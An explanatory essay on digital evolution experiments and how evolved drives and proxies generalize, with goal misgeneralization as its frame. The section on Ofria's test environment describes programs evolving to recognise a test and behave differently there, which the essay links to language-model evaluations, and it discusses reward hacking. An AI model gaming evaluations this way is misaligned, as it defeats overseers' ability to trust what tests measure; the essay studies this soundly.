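# What digital evolution experiments show about emergent drives and how they generalize

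## What digital evolution is and what counts as a drive

Digital evolution is evolution by copying, mutation and selection in a population of programs or simulated agents. Biologists use it to observe thousands of generations, and engineers use it to breed designs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, in which evolution requires replication, variation and differences in fitness, meaning how many descendants an individual leaves. Evolution therefore doesn't require DNA, and any data can evolve if a computer copies it with occasional errors and the copies compete for something scarce.

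Such populations have repeatedly come to behave as if they wanted things. Simulated prey turn away from predators, and artificial bees prefer a steady meal to a gamble with the same average value, though no programmer wrote in these tendencies. A drive is a persistent tendency to seek or avoid some kind of situation. AI safety researchers are interested in evolved drives because training a neural network also keeps whatever scores well, without anyone specifying what the network should pursue.

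### Copying, mutation, selection

The biologist Thomas Ray ran the first successful experiments with self-copying programs in the early 1990s, in a system called Tierra. Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, has since become the most widely used platform. An organism in either system is a short program containing instructions that copy it. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes how the program copies itself into fresh memory one instruction at a time, occasionally writing a random instruction in place of the correct one. Most of these mutations are harmful, but a few let the offspring copy itself faster.

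Selection needs no added mechanism because programs compete for limited space. An Avida world has a fixed number of places, and each new program takes one at random, overwriting whatever was there. Suppose one program needs 90 processor cycles per copy and its rival needs 100. If they start in equal numbers, then after 900 cycles, before crowding sets in, the first has doubled ten times and the second nine, so the first has twice as many descendants. In Tierra, where programs gained an advantage only by copying faster, they grew shorter, and some dropped their own copying code and ran their neighbours' instead.

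### With a score and without one

Experimenters can also control selection directly. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) bred simulated bumblebees to collect nectar. Each of the 100 bees in a generation had 28 genes that specified a small neural network and its learning rule. Each bee made 100 flights alone over a field of blue and yellow flowers, and its score was the average nectar per flight. The computer then drew 50 pairs of parents, favouring high scorers, and mixed each pair's genes to produce two offspring, adding mutations. It repeated this process for 500 generations. Lehman and colleagues compare this kind of selection to horse breeding, because the experimenter decides beforehand what counts as good. The experimenter writes that criterion as a formula, called the fitness function.

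Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) used no fitness formula in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. Their agents, more than 60,000 at once in the largest worlds, live on a grid where every action uses energy and water. An agent that runs short loses health and dies. One that has gathered enough to provision a child can reproduce, and the child inherits its parent's neural network with small random changes to the weights. Agents still differ in fitness, in the sense of how many descendants they leave, but the code doesn't compute it. Avida is an intermediate case, since the experimenter may reward chosen tasks, such as adding two numbers, with extra processor time that lets a program copy itself sooner.

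A simulation without a fitness function still has a designer, who chooses how much energy a step uses and how fast food grows back. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, tuned the birth and death rates of their simulated ecology so that both species would last long enough to evolve. Removing the fitness function changes the kind of mistake a designer can make. A fitness function may reward the wrong thing, and Lehman and colleagues collected a category of cases in which one did. In an ecology without one, selection favors only survival and reproduction under the physics the designer wrote, including any bugs in it.

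Lehman and colleagues call evolution without a target outcome open-ended. In machine learning, open-ended training means that tasks, worlds or opponents keep changing, so no fixed task defines success. Stricter definitions exist, but none is generally accepted. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if its products keep getting harder to predict when the observer stops learning, but become easier to predict when the observer has studied more of them. Flicking through television channels meets only the first condition. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) still found no rigorous definition in earlier work, and *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places many current AI systems on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

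### Where a drive can sit

A hypothetical forager lives on a plain where berries grow only on patches of blue ground. The patches are in different places in each lifetime, and the forager eats any berry it steps on. It sees colour from far away but smells berries only faintly. After thousands of generations, foragers walk to the nearest blue patch and stay there. An observer would say they have a drive towards blue. That would describe their behaviour correctly, but quite different inherited mechanisms could produce it.

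The forager may inherit the behaviour itself. In that case it is born with a finished policy, the rule by which an agent turns what it senses into actions. For example, it turns left when it senses blue on its left. It learns nothing during its life. The agents of Bejjani and colleagues work this way. Their small networks have no memory and change only by mutation, between parent and child.

An agent may instead inherit a reward function, an evolved rule that tells it which events during its life count as good or bad, such as standing on blue counting as good. It is born with a random policy, which is trained afresh in every lifetime by reinforcement learning, a family of methods that shift a policy towards actions that brought reward. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes two loops, an outer one in which selection and mutation shape the reward and an inner one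 in which the individual learns to obtain it. Kanagawa and Doya built their prey and predators this way. Four inherited weights set the reward for eating, for moving, and for seeing prey or predators, while newborns start from random networks. *Habitats* (2026) evolves rewards in the form of small Python programs and trains a new policy against each new program.

The last possibility, and the easiest to overlook, is that the drive lies in a bias of the learning rule. Suppose the forager's only reward is eating and its policy at birth is random, but its learning rule adjusts the connections from the colour sensor much faster than those from the nose. After a few meals on blue ground, it heads for blue like the others. Niv and colleagues traced their bees' preference for flowers with steady nectar to such a bias. The bees valued nectar by its amount, but their evolved learning rule weighted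 the latest flower so heavily that one empty visit made them avoid a variable type for some time.

An inherited reward can differ from fitness, and often should. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the best reward function as the one that gives a learner the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. They used exhaustive search, not evolution, to test 3,240 reward functions on an agent in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness depended only on how much time the agent spent not hungry, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst. The best overall gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Rewards that made drinking too attractive produced agents that ate too rarely.

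Avoiding thirst is a proxy in that world, meaning something that went along with success during selection or training and that the agent came to pursue. Blue ground is another. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect learners to pick up proxies that are simpler than the real objective or that give more frequent feedback. They point to humans, whom evolution selected for genetic fitness but who mostly care about things like food and love. A proxy can serve an agent very well as long as it stays linked to success.

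### What a changed world brings out

All of these foragers behave the same way on the blue plain. Telling them apart requires a transfer test, which puts agents in a different world from the one in which they evolved or were trained. The table shows how newborn foragers behave on three altered plains.

| Where the drive sits | A rock wall with one gap stands before the blue patch | Berries grow on red ground, blue is bare | Berries grow on any colour, only smell marks them |
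|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Pushes against the rock and starves | Walks to blue and starves | Walks to blue, eats only by luck |
| Inherited reward | Learns the way through the gap | Learns to reach blue, stays there and starves | Learns to reach blue, eats only by luck |
| Learning bias | Learns the way through the gap | Learns to seek red and thrives | Chases the colour of its last meal |

No single column separates all three, so one transfer test may not be enough. The result also depends on the animals' age. An adult that had learned on the blue plain would keep its habit on the red one until it had gone hungry for some time, whatever its learning rule. An experimenter therefore has to state whether the agents enter the new world as newborns and whether they keep learning there.

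The forager with a fixed policy shows both ways a transfer can go wrong. At the rock wall it suffers a capability failure, which means it behaves incompetently in a new situation. On the red plain it walks competently to a specific kind of place, but that place is useless. This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in a new situation, after training in which that goal and the intended one led to the same behaviour. If both changes happen together, the forager with an inherited reward is a more striking example. It works out how to get through the gap in the wall, which none of its ancestors had to do, and then starves on bare blue ground with red berries in plain view.

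Langosco and colleagues test for goal misgeneralization by examining the agent's path. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little of the intended reward and its path is more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for an unoptimized policy. Their examples include a game agent that learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new environment, which they take to mean that it could do the task after a little further tuning. Without this requirement, a forager with no way of reaching red ground would count as having the wrong goal, even though it fails because it cannot get to the food.

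Both definitions refer to an intended goal, but nobody intends a goal in an ecology without a score, so fitness has to take its place. This works for the forager, whose preference for blue once increased its number of descendants and now reduces it. However, it means that a goal is "wrong" relative to selection rather than to what a designer wanted.

Deaths alone can't distinguish the two failures, since the forager at the wall and the forager on bare blue ground both starve. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) similarly notes that in real settings an AI system with a wrong goal may often be incompetent too, which blurs the distinction. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A better internal map would rescue an agent lost behind the wall, but it would only help an agent that plans its way to bare blue ground get there faster. *The Alignment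 Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that improving a system's model of the world can make goal misgeneralization worse in this way.

None of this vocabulary implies an inner life. When Kanagawa and Doya write that fear evolved in prey, they mean that the inherited reward for seeing a predator became negative. In experiments without learning, the same word can only describe a pattern of movement. Shah and colleagues likewise attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to performing the task well, and they explicitly do not require the system to represent the goal internally or "desire" to pursue it.

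### What an experiment has to report

Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, lists details that any description of an evolving robot population should contain, including the population size, the number of generations, what the fitness function rewards, how selection works and whether individuals learn. These details describe what the experimenter built, but they are not enough to show that a drive evolved and that a particular pressure produced it.

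Evidence for an evolved drive should include the number of runs, meaning independent repetitions of the experiment, each from its own random seed. The members of one population share ancestors, so 60,000 agents with the same habit may all have inherited it from a single chance mutation. Chance strongly affects the results. In five of the ten runs by Niv and colleagues, bees that chose flowers by their rewards never evolved. The count should also include discarded runs. Kanagawa and Doya, for example, report that they used five of thirteen runs for their richest food setting because of extinctions.

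It also needs a control world without the supposed cause. In Niv and colleagues' experiment, the steady flower had also been the richer one while the bees evolved, so their preference for it might have been left over from that. To check, they bred new populations in fields where neither flower varied. Those bees still preferred steady flowers when they first met variable ones, which ruled out that explanation. For the blue-seeking forager, the matching control is a plain where berries grow equally on every colour. If foragers that evolved there still head for blue, berries don't explain the preference.

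Finally, the transfer test must use an environment where the proxy and success no longer go together. A larger plain with the same berries on the same blue ground would show little more than that the foragers can walk further. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) tested an unusual Avida program, which had evolved in one of 50 populations, on two lengthened versions of trails its ancestors had followed and on two entirely new trails.

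## Avida programs that counted steps and programs that detected a test

The unusual program that Grabowski and colleagues moved to new trails had evolved a way to count its steps. This surprised them completely, since they had designed the experiment to study memory and nothing in it rewarded counting. Because they could read the program instruction by instruction, they could explain why the counter worked on the trails where it evolved and what went wrong on other trails. Their explanation requires some knowledge of how an Avida program runs.

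### How a program earns speed

An Avida program is a circular list of simple instructions that a simulated processor executes in order. The processor has three registers, each holding one number, and a pointer that marks the next instruction. Some instructions change or compare numbers, and others create loops by sending the pointer back to an earlier position. To reproduce, a program must copy all its instructions and then execute one that splits off the copy. A program that never executes that instruction leaves no descendants, even if it does everything else well.

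In the trail experiments, programs earned extra processor time by following a winding trail of food cells, which made them run faster. Each program had its own grid, so programs never met and competed only for places in the population. Added instructions let a program step forward, turn by 45 degrees and sense its current cell. The sensor returned 0 for ordinary food, 2 for food where the trail turned right, 4 for food where it turned left and −1 for an empty cell off the trail.

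Grabowski's doctoral dissertation, *The Evolutionary Origins of Memory Use in Navigation* (2009), defines a program's score as the number of different trail cells it visits minus its steps onto empty cells, all divided by the trail's length. Execution speed rises exponentially with the score, doubling for each new trail cell not offset by a step onto an empty cell. Fitness is this speed divided by the number of instructions the program needs to copy itself, so wasted instructions also lower fitness.

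### A counter nobody selected for

Grabowski and colleagues ran 50 populations of up to 3,600 programs each for 250,000 updates, Avida's unit of time. The population that evolved the counter went through about 11,200 generations. Every population descended from a 100-instruction program that could only copy itself. Each newborn started at random on one of four trails, two with only right turns and two with only left turns.

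The programs had no sensor for the end of a trail, so the researchers thought the best program would walk one step past the end, sense an empty cell and stop. Programs in other populations did this. The step-counting program also did it on left-turn trails, but on right-turn trails it never touched an empty cell. It walked to the end, turned round and retraced its path while it finished copying itself. The score ignored repeat visits to food cells, so walking back over them did not lower its score.

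The one population with a counter ranked seventh of the 50 by trail score in Grabowski's figures, so six populations scored higher without counting steps.

The counter is a loop of 16 instructions. On a right-turn trail, each pass points the program along the trail, moves it one cell and adds one to a register. The loop ends when the register reaches 128, after 127 steps. The number 128 comes from an instruction in the loop that copies the pointer's current position into another register, and that instruction happens to be at position 128 in the program. By an accident of design, both right-turn trails had 127 steps after their third turn.

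Grabowski and colleagues traced the program's ancestors back to the start. The ability to move appeared within seven generations and nearly doubled fitness. Around generation 1,570, three simultaneous mutations created part of the later counter and lowered fitness to about 97 per cent of the parent's. A later mutation completed that stretch of code and nearly quadrupled execution speed. Around generation 3,300, two loops merged into one, with no effect on fitness. Around generation 9,625, a single instruction inserted ahead of the loop pushed the position-reading instruction to place 128. The program with this insertion was the first in its line to manage both left-turn and right-turn trails. Replay experiments, which restart evolution from stored ancestors, could show how much of this sequence was luck.

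### Four new trails

The transfer tests included two lengthened trails and two unfamiliar ones. In each pair, one trail had left turns and the other had right turns. On the lengthened left-turn trail, the program walked to the new end, took one step past it and stopped, as it always had. On the lengthened right-turn trail, it turned back while there was still food ahead.

The program did worse on unfamiliar trails. On the one with left turns, it turned the wrong way at the first corner, took a few steps over empty ground and stopped without reproducing. The one with right turns was longer than any trail its ancestors had walked. The program followed it to the end and stopped one step past it, but failed to copy itself there too, according to a record of the instructions it executed.

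In both failures to reproduce, the program got stuck in its counting loop and never reached the instruction that splits off the copy, which comes after the loop. On left-turn trails the loop counts rotations instead of steps, and it works only if the first corner comes after two or three steps, as it did on the ancestral trails. If the corner comes later, the program cycles through its code forever. On the unfamiliar right-turn trail, the opening stretch did not match the pattern that normally triggers the exit, so the program stayed in the loop and kept walking.

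The team checked which instructions mattered by replacing them one at a time with an instruction that does nothing. Of the 16 in the loop, six mattered on both types of trail, six only on right-turn trails, two only on left-turn trails and two on neither. The counting instruction was essential on left-turn trails but not on right-turn ones. Without it, the program stopped at the first left turn and never reproduced. On a right-turn trail, it lost its way at the second turn but still copied itself, much more slowly than the intact program.

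In her dissertation, Grabowski tested the left-turn explanation more directly. When she moved the starting point on a new left-turn trail closer to the first corner, the same program completed the trail. Her right-turn results are harder to reconcile with the later paper. The program reproduced on a new right-turn trail, even with seven extra steps before the first corner, so it does not fail on every new right-turn trail. The trail in the later paper may have been longer or have opened differently.

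The two failures to reproduce are capability failures, since the program's code gets stuck. The early turn on the lengthened right-turn trail comes closer to goal misgeneralization, because the program still walks competently but stops at a distance that used to mark the end of the food. Calling that distance a goal would overstate it, because it is the address of an instruction, and a single insertion earlier in the code would change it.

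Evolving on more varied trails can produce a program that handles new trails better. Grabowski also evolved 50 populations on five trails that mixed left and right turns. The best program from these runs used an 11-instruction movement loop that stepped, sensed the cell and turned accordingly. It completed two new trails on grids of sizes it had not evolved on. The step-counter failed to reproduce on four of the five mixed trails because it got stuck at the first change of direction. This compares two hand-picked programs, so it doesn't show how often variety helps.

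### Programs that learned which way to turn

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (2020), Pontes, Mobley and colleagues removed one of the regularities of the earlier trails. Food and empty cells kept the same sensor values, but the two turn cues were now random numbers between 1 and 100, drawn afresh for each program and constant during its life. The number 37 might mean left in one lifetime and right, or nothing, in the next. A program could not inherit the meaning of a cue, so it had to learn it to walk the trail without errors.

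The researchers ran 50 populations in each of four environments, which differed in how the trails began. Each environment had four trails, and each program encountered only one of them. The table gives the number of runs whose most common program could finish the trails in its environment.

| Environment | How the trails began | Runs that finished | Of these, runs with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
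| One fixed turn | First turn always right | 18 of 50 | 3 |
| Two fixed turns | First turn left, second right | 13 of 50 | 5 |
| Nutrient cued | An odd number of food cells before the first turn meant left, an even number right | 23 of 50 | 3 |
| Random start | First two turns unpredictable | 0 of 50 | 0 |

Most of the other programs that finished used what Pontes and colleagues call error recovery. Such a program turns in a default direction at every corner and, if it lands on an empty cell, steps back and tries the other direction. It never learns from the mistake, and it typically scores about 80 per cent of the maximum. The programs that learned used a strategy the researchers call imprinting. They linked a cue to a direction once, early in life, and then took the remaining corners correctly, scoring 97 to 99 per cent.

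Learning evolved in only about 7 per cent of the 200 runs, including those whose learners did not finish. In the random-start environment, no learners evolved and no program got past the first turn, although learning would have been just as useful there. Pontes and colleagues conclude that evolution first needs something predictable from which to build reflexes, such as sensing a cue or retreating from an empty cell. The ancestry of their learners supports this. In all 21 lineages they traced, movement evolved first, then sensing, then reflexive navigation and then learning. In one lineage, a single mutation made a program store the current cue after an error, and its score rose from 81 to 98 per cent in one generation. The code for storing a cue had been there for many generations without being useful.

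They also suggest that learning stayed rare where it could evolve because error recovery already worked well, and because a short program that makes more mistakes can reproduce sooner than a long one that makes fewer. A lack of memory was not the obstacle. In the cue-switching experiment described below, learning evolved about as often when they cut the available memory from 26 numbers to two.

The strategy that worked better on the trails where it evolved often worked worse on other trails. Programs with error recovery finished every trail tested. Most imprinting programs relied on how their ancestral trails began. For example, if the first turn had always been to the right, a program could treat the first turn cue it met as the cue for right. These programs scored poorly on trails that began differently. Only two imprinting programs, both from the nutrient-cued environment, could learn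 on any trail.

### When the cues switched

Pontes and colleagues also swapped the meanings of the two turn cues partway along a trail. The two general imprinters could not revise what they had learned, so they took wrong turns and stepped onto empty cells. They still reached the end of the trail because their code retained an older error-recovery reflex.

In a second experiment, the researchers included the switch while the programs were evolving, placing it about 85 per cent of the way along each trail. Of 900 runs, 18 evolved some ability to relearn. In ten of these, the programs could adjust to any number of switches on any trail, and even to a completely new pair of cues, although their ancestors had met only one switch per lifetime. The programs in the other eight had various limits, such as learning only some pairs of numbers. None of the 200 runs in the first experiment ended with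 programs that could relearn. Some of their lineages had once contained such programs, but selection did not preserve the ability where cues never changed, and later descendants could learn only once.

The programs had no access to their own score, so they needed another way to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Pontes and colleagues say that an "intrinsic value system" evolved alongside the behaviour. A learner that lands on an empty cell backs away, which they interpret as a negative valuation, and it then associates that outcome with the cue that led there. After that, the cue alone triggers the avoidance. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Cognition*, Pontes (2021) puts a value system at the core of all cognition.

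This is a reasonable description of the behaviour, and avoiding empty cells qualifies as a drive. But the programs contain no separate reward function that a researcher could read out. Pontes and colleagues describe the evaluations as implicit in the program that controls behaviour. The drive is part of the inherited policy, which also determines what the program learns from. Switching the turn cues changes what a program has to learn but doesn't change its inherited aversion. To test the aversion, researchers could put food on cells that return −1 and see whether the programs still back away.

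### Ofria's test environment

Lehman and colleagues describe a different problem that Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, ran into while studying how programs adapt to high mutation rates. Programs could gain an advantage by performing rewarded tasks, which made them faster, or by becoming robust to harmful mutations. To study robustness alone, Ofria tried to keep programs from getting faster. After each mutation, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

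Copying rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. The system kept these programs because a program that doesn't copy itself is not faster than its parent. Back in the main population, they received other inputs and copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

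Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as the main one. This slowed the rise but did not end it. Programs now used the randomness to perform the tasks that gave them speed only some of the time. A program that performs such a task half the time has an even chance of showing no improvement in the test. If it passes, it can use the task to gain speed in the main population. The repair that finally worked tracked copying rates down each line of descent, without a separate test, and removed any program that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

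A condition that stops the copying when certain numbers arrive can explain the first response, and a task performed at random can explain the second, without a general drive to escape detection. Each small change that let a fast-replicating program pass the test left more copies of itself. The case shows that selection can make programs behave differently under test than elsewhere whenever they can detect a difference between the two situations. The same problem affects tests of language models.

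This is much weaker evidence than the trail experiments. Lehman and colleagues don't report the number of runs, a rate or any program code for it. An earlier version also differs on a central detail. In the magazine Discover (2005), Ofria said that the programs stopped processing numbers when they recognized the test, whereas in the later version they stopped copying themselves. Either response would get a mutant through the test, but the first only switches off the rewarded tasks, while the second switches off reproduction. The learning study, by contrast, has a public archive, *Data from: The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (2019), which holds about seven gigabytes of results and settings, along with the code of selected programs.

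### What a collection of surprises can prove

Ofria's story is one of 32 in Lehman and colleagues' collection. They asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" selection. The people who ran the experiments supplied the stories and became co-authors, so the collection is good evidence that such things happen across many systems and laboratories. We can't tell from it how often they happen, because the organizers picked the most striking cases and nobody counted the experiments that produced no surprise. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out.

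The ordinary literature has the opposite bias. As they point out, papers usually report the final, successful experiment and leave out the attempts in which evolution exploited a bug or a badly chosen score. Someone who read only published papers would therefore underestimate how often this happens, though the collection might lead them to overestimate it.

The collection also gives a simpler account of the step-counter than the detailed study does. In the collection, the program stops "exactly at the trail's end" after a fixed number of steps, whereas in the detailed study it turns around and walks back, and it fails to reproduce on either unfamiliar trail. Someone who knew only the shorter account could easily think the program's skill was more general than it was.

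### A flawed rule or a narrow world

The test environment was part of the world in which Ofria's programs evolved, so they were not failing in a new one. It determined which mutants survived, and programs that stopped there left more descendants. The flaw was in the selection rule, which removed programs that looked fast in the test, while Ofria wanted to remove programs that were fast. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Comparing what the rule measures with what the designer wanted reveals the problem without a transfer test, and a better rule fixes it.

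The step-counter had no such rule to exploit. The experiment's designers wanted programs to follow trails, the score rewarded following trails, and the program followed them. It went wrong only when the trails changed. Varied trails would have removed the accidental 127 steps, while a different scoring formula on the same four trails would have left them in place.

Two other cases from Lehman and colleagues show the same division. When Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures in the 1990s, he hoped they would walk, and he scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten seconds. Instead, he got tall, rigid bodies that scored well by falling over. The score was wrong because it rewarded falling as well as walking. Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. It did so perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory. In this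 case the score was right, but the conditions during evolution were too uniform.

The two problems are easy to confuse. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted neural networks to learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison, so they changed which were which in every generation. The networks scored well while ignoring most of what they sensed, because food and poison always alternated and a network could succeed by treating each object as the opposite of the last. Lehman and colleagues list this under misspecified fitness functions, but the score rewarded the right choices. The fault was in the order of the objects, and the researchers fixed it by shuffling them.

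## Evolved reward signals that misrepresent the world

The programs that Pontes and colleagues evolved had an aversion to empty cells, but nobody could separate it from the rest of the code and compare it with fitness. Other experiments give each agent two inherited parts, one that chooses actions and one that evaluates the results. Researchers can run every possible situation through the evaluating part and record what it would reward. What it rewards often differs from what improves fitness, even in agents that do well.

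### Why a learner needs an inherited evaluation

Nolfi and Floreano (1999) point out in *Learning and Evolution* that selection works from a single number per life, such as the count of offspring. A learner receives a constant stream of sensations, but these indicate only very indirectly how well it is doing or how it should change. A forager can't count its descendants before deciding whether to eat a berry, so it needs an immediate signal, which has to come from what it senses.

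Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that a learner can't get its reward signal from learning alone. Learning an evaluation requires another evaluation to tell good changes from bad ones, so at least one must be innate to end the regress. They call this innate part a motivation system, with pleasure and pain as familiar examples. The inherited reward weights of Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey are another example.

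Batali and Grundy expected strong selection for accurate evaluations, because an animal that enjoys harmful things will tend to do them. However, selection acts on an evaluation only through the behaviour it produces. An error that never changes behaviour does not affect fitness, and one that pushes a limited learner in a useful direction increases it.

### Ackley and Littman's two networks

Several later experiments adapted the design in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992). *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt it and gives the fullest of the later accounts of how it worked. Agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores, walls, and trees that gave shelter. Each agent had two small neural networks. The action network turned what the agent sensed into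 a move, and the evaluation network turned the same input into a single number rating the situation. Agents inherited the starting weights of both networks, but only the action network's weights changed during life.

The reward at each step was the change in the rating. If a step towards a plant raises the rating from 0.4 to 0.6, the reward is +0.2, and learning makes that step more likely in similar situations. If the agent had inherited a low rating for plants, the same step would have brought a negative reward, and the agent would have learned to avoid food. Its own experience could not correct the inherited rating, so the correction could come only through selection among its descendants.

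According to Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, Ackley and Littman's populations lasted longest when they combined learning with evolution. Two other effects appeared in runs of more than three million steps. In the first, known as the Baldwin effect, approaching plants gradually became innate, whereas early agents had to learn it. In the second, called shielding, agents behaved well from birth, so errors in the network that guided their learning mattered less and selection no longer removed them.

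The statistical support for these results is weak. Ackley and Littman reported no variances or significance tests and left out the learning rates. Their task was also easy for an evaluation network because, as Batali and Grundy note, the network's inputs included the agent's health and energy, which determined whether the agent died or reproduced.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each variant, each capped at 2,000 steps. Populations that both learned and evolved survived for 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone, 905 for networks with fixed random weights, 864 for random walkers and 837 for evolution alone. Adding evolution to learning gained only about 60 steps. The agents that only learned inherited nothing, so selection could not have shaped the evaluations that trained them. When the researchers replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable if-then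 rules, populations that only learned averaged 1,149 steps, longer than the networks survived with both learning and evolution. The trials were far too short to show whether shielding would appear again.

### Sixteen states and four actions

Batali and Grundy removed the health and energy inputs. They built three worlds, each with 16 states numbered 0 to 15. The agent sees only the current state's number, as four binary digits. In a given state, each of its four actions always leads to the same next state. Every state has a fitness value of −1, 0 or +1, which the agent never observes.

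| World | What an action does | Fitness of the state it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-flipping | Flips one of the four bits | +1 for two ones, 0 for one or none, −1 for three or four |
| Adding | Adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the number, wrapping round after 15 | −1, 0 or +1 if the remainder after division by 3 is 0, 1 or 2 |
| Small world | Moves one, two or three numbers ahead, in an order that changes from state to state | +1 if the remainder after division by 4 is 0, −1 if it is 1, otherwise 0 |

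In the bit-flipping world, the state 0001 has a fitness of 0. Flipping the last bit gives 0000, which also has a fitness of 0. Flipping any other bit gives 0011, 0101 or 1001, each with two ones and a fitness of +1. The researchers add this +1 to the agent's total, but the agent receives only the new bits. It can learn to favour such a flip only if its inherited evaluation already gives the new state a high value.

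The agents chose actions in one of three ways. Direct agents used a network that turned a state into an action. Predicting agents used a network to score each possible action and took the one with the highest score. Modelling agents predicted the next state for each action, then used an evaluation network to score the predictions.

Each kind of agent had an innate version, with all weights fixed for life, and a learning version, in which the evaluation network stayed fixed but the other network changed. In direct agents, an evaluation above 0.5 made the last action more likely, and a lower one made it less likely. Predicting agents learned to forecast the evaluation. Modelling agents trained on the states that actually followed, so the evaluation affected which actions they chose but not what they learned.

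Each population had 60 agents. Offspring inherited the weights their parents were born with, plus random changes, and never the weights their parents had learned. Learning agents met every state 100 or 500 times, and their early mistakes counted towards their average fitness. The table compares the innate version with the learning version that met every state 500 times, at generation 200 and averaged over ten runs.

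| Kind of agent | Bit-flipping: innate / learning | Adding: innate / learning | Small world: innate / learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.45 / 0.50 | 0.44 / 0.63 |
| Predicting | 0.77 / 0.62 | 0.59 / 0.43 | 0.54 / 0.55 |
| Modelling | 0.53 / 0.48 | 0.33 / 0.29 | 0.38 / 0.55 |

Learning clearly helped only in the small world, and only for direct and modelling agents. Batali and Grundy's explanation is that the small world has the simplest action effects and the fitness values that are easiest to learn. They measure how hard fitness values are to learn by dividing the difference in fitness between each pair of states by the number of bits that differ, then taking the root mean square over all pairs. The result is 0.42 for the small world, 0.57 for bit-flipping and 0.60 for adding. A low value means that similar states tend to have similar fitness, which makes an evaluation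 easier to evolve. In the small world, evolution could therefore find a useful evaluation while learning handled the effects of actions, and these two tasks together were easier than evolving the right action for every state.

Evaluations could be useful without being accurate. With 100 rounds of learning, the correlation between a direct agent's evaluations and true fitness rose to just over 0.7 in the small world. In the bit-flipping world, the correlation levelled off near 0.25, yet average fitness was about the same because those agents relied more on innate responses.

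A control experiment shows how innate behaviour can weaken selection for accurate evaluations. Batali and Grundy gave the learning network random weights at every birth, so agents could inherit an evaluation but no behaviour. Predicting agents did much worse than those that inherited both, but their evaluations became more accurate, which fits Ackley and Littman's shielding effect. Direct agents' evaluations, however, reached about the same accuracy either way.

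The Baldwin effect also appeared. In one small-world run, newborn predicting agents from generation 400 outperformed predicting agents from generation 20 that had already learned for 100 rounds.

### Errors that helped and errors that cost

Batali and Grundy published the complete evaluations of one direct agent from the small world.

| States | True fitness | The agent's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
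| 0, 4, 8, 12 | +1 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| 2, 10, 14 | 0 | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 1, 5, 9, 13 | −1 | 0.00 to 0.26 |

Seven of the eight even-numbered states get a high value, and every odd-numbered state gets a low one. The evaluation therefore comes close to checking only the last bit. Evenness is a good proxy in this world because every state worth +1 is even and every harmful state is odd. A predicting agent from a separate run had almost the same evaluations, including the inflated ones for states 2, 10 and 14.

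These errors can help because the direct agent's learning rule has only two grades, above and below 0.5, while fitness has three. From state 12, the agent can reach only state 13, which is harmful, or states 14 and 15, which are neutral. An evaluation that rewarded only the states worth +1 would discourage every action there, even the safe ones. Because the agent overvalues state 14, it learns to go there and avoids 13. Similarly, overvaluing states 2 and 10 gives the agent a safe place to go from states 0 and 8.

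Learning under this evaluation greatly improved the agent. At birth, its most likely action led to a state worth +1 from five of the 16 states and to a harmful state from four. After learning, it led to a state worth +1 from ten and to a harmful state from none.

The errors also caused the agent to miss some rewards. A state worth +1 was within reach from 12 of the 16 states, and the trained agent usually missed it from only two of them, 7 and 11. From 7 it went to 10 instead of 8, and from 11 it went to 14 instead of 12. States 10 and 14 were both neutral but overvalued.

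Modelling agents trained directly on the states that followed their actions, yet their predictions grew slightly less accurate over the generations. After training, one agent predicted only states 8 to 11, whatever action it took. These predictions discard the first two bits of the state's number, but fitness in the small world depends only on the last two, so the agent lost nothing relevant to fitness and had fewer states to evaluate.

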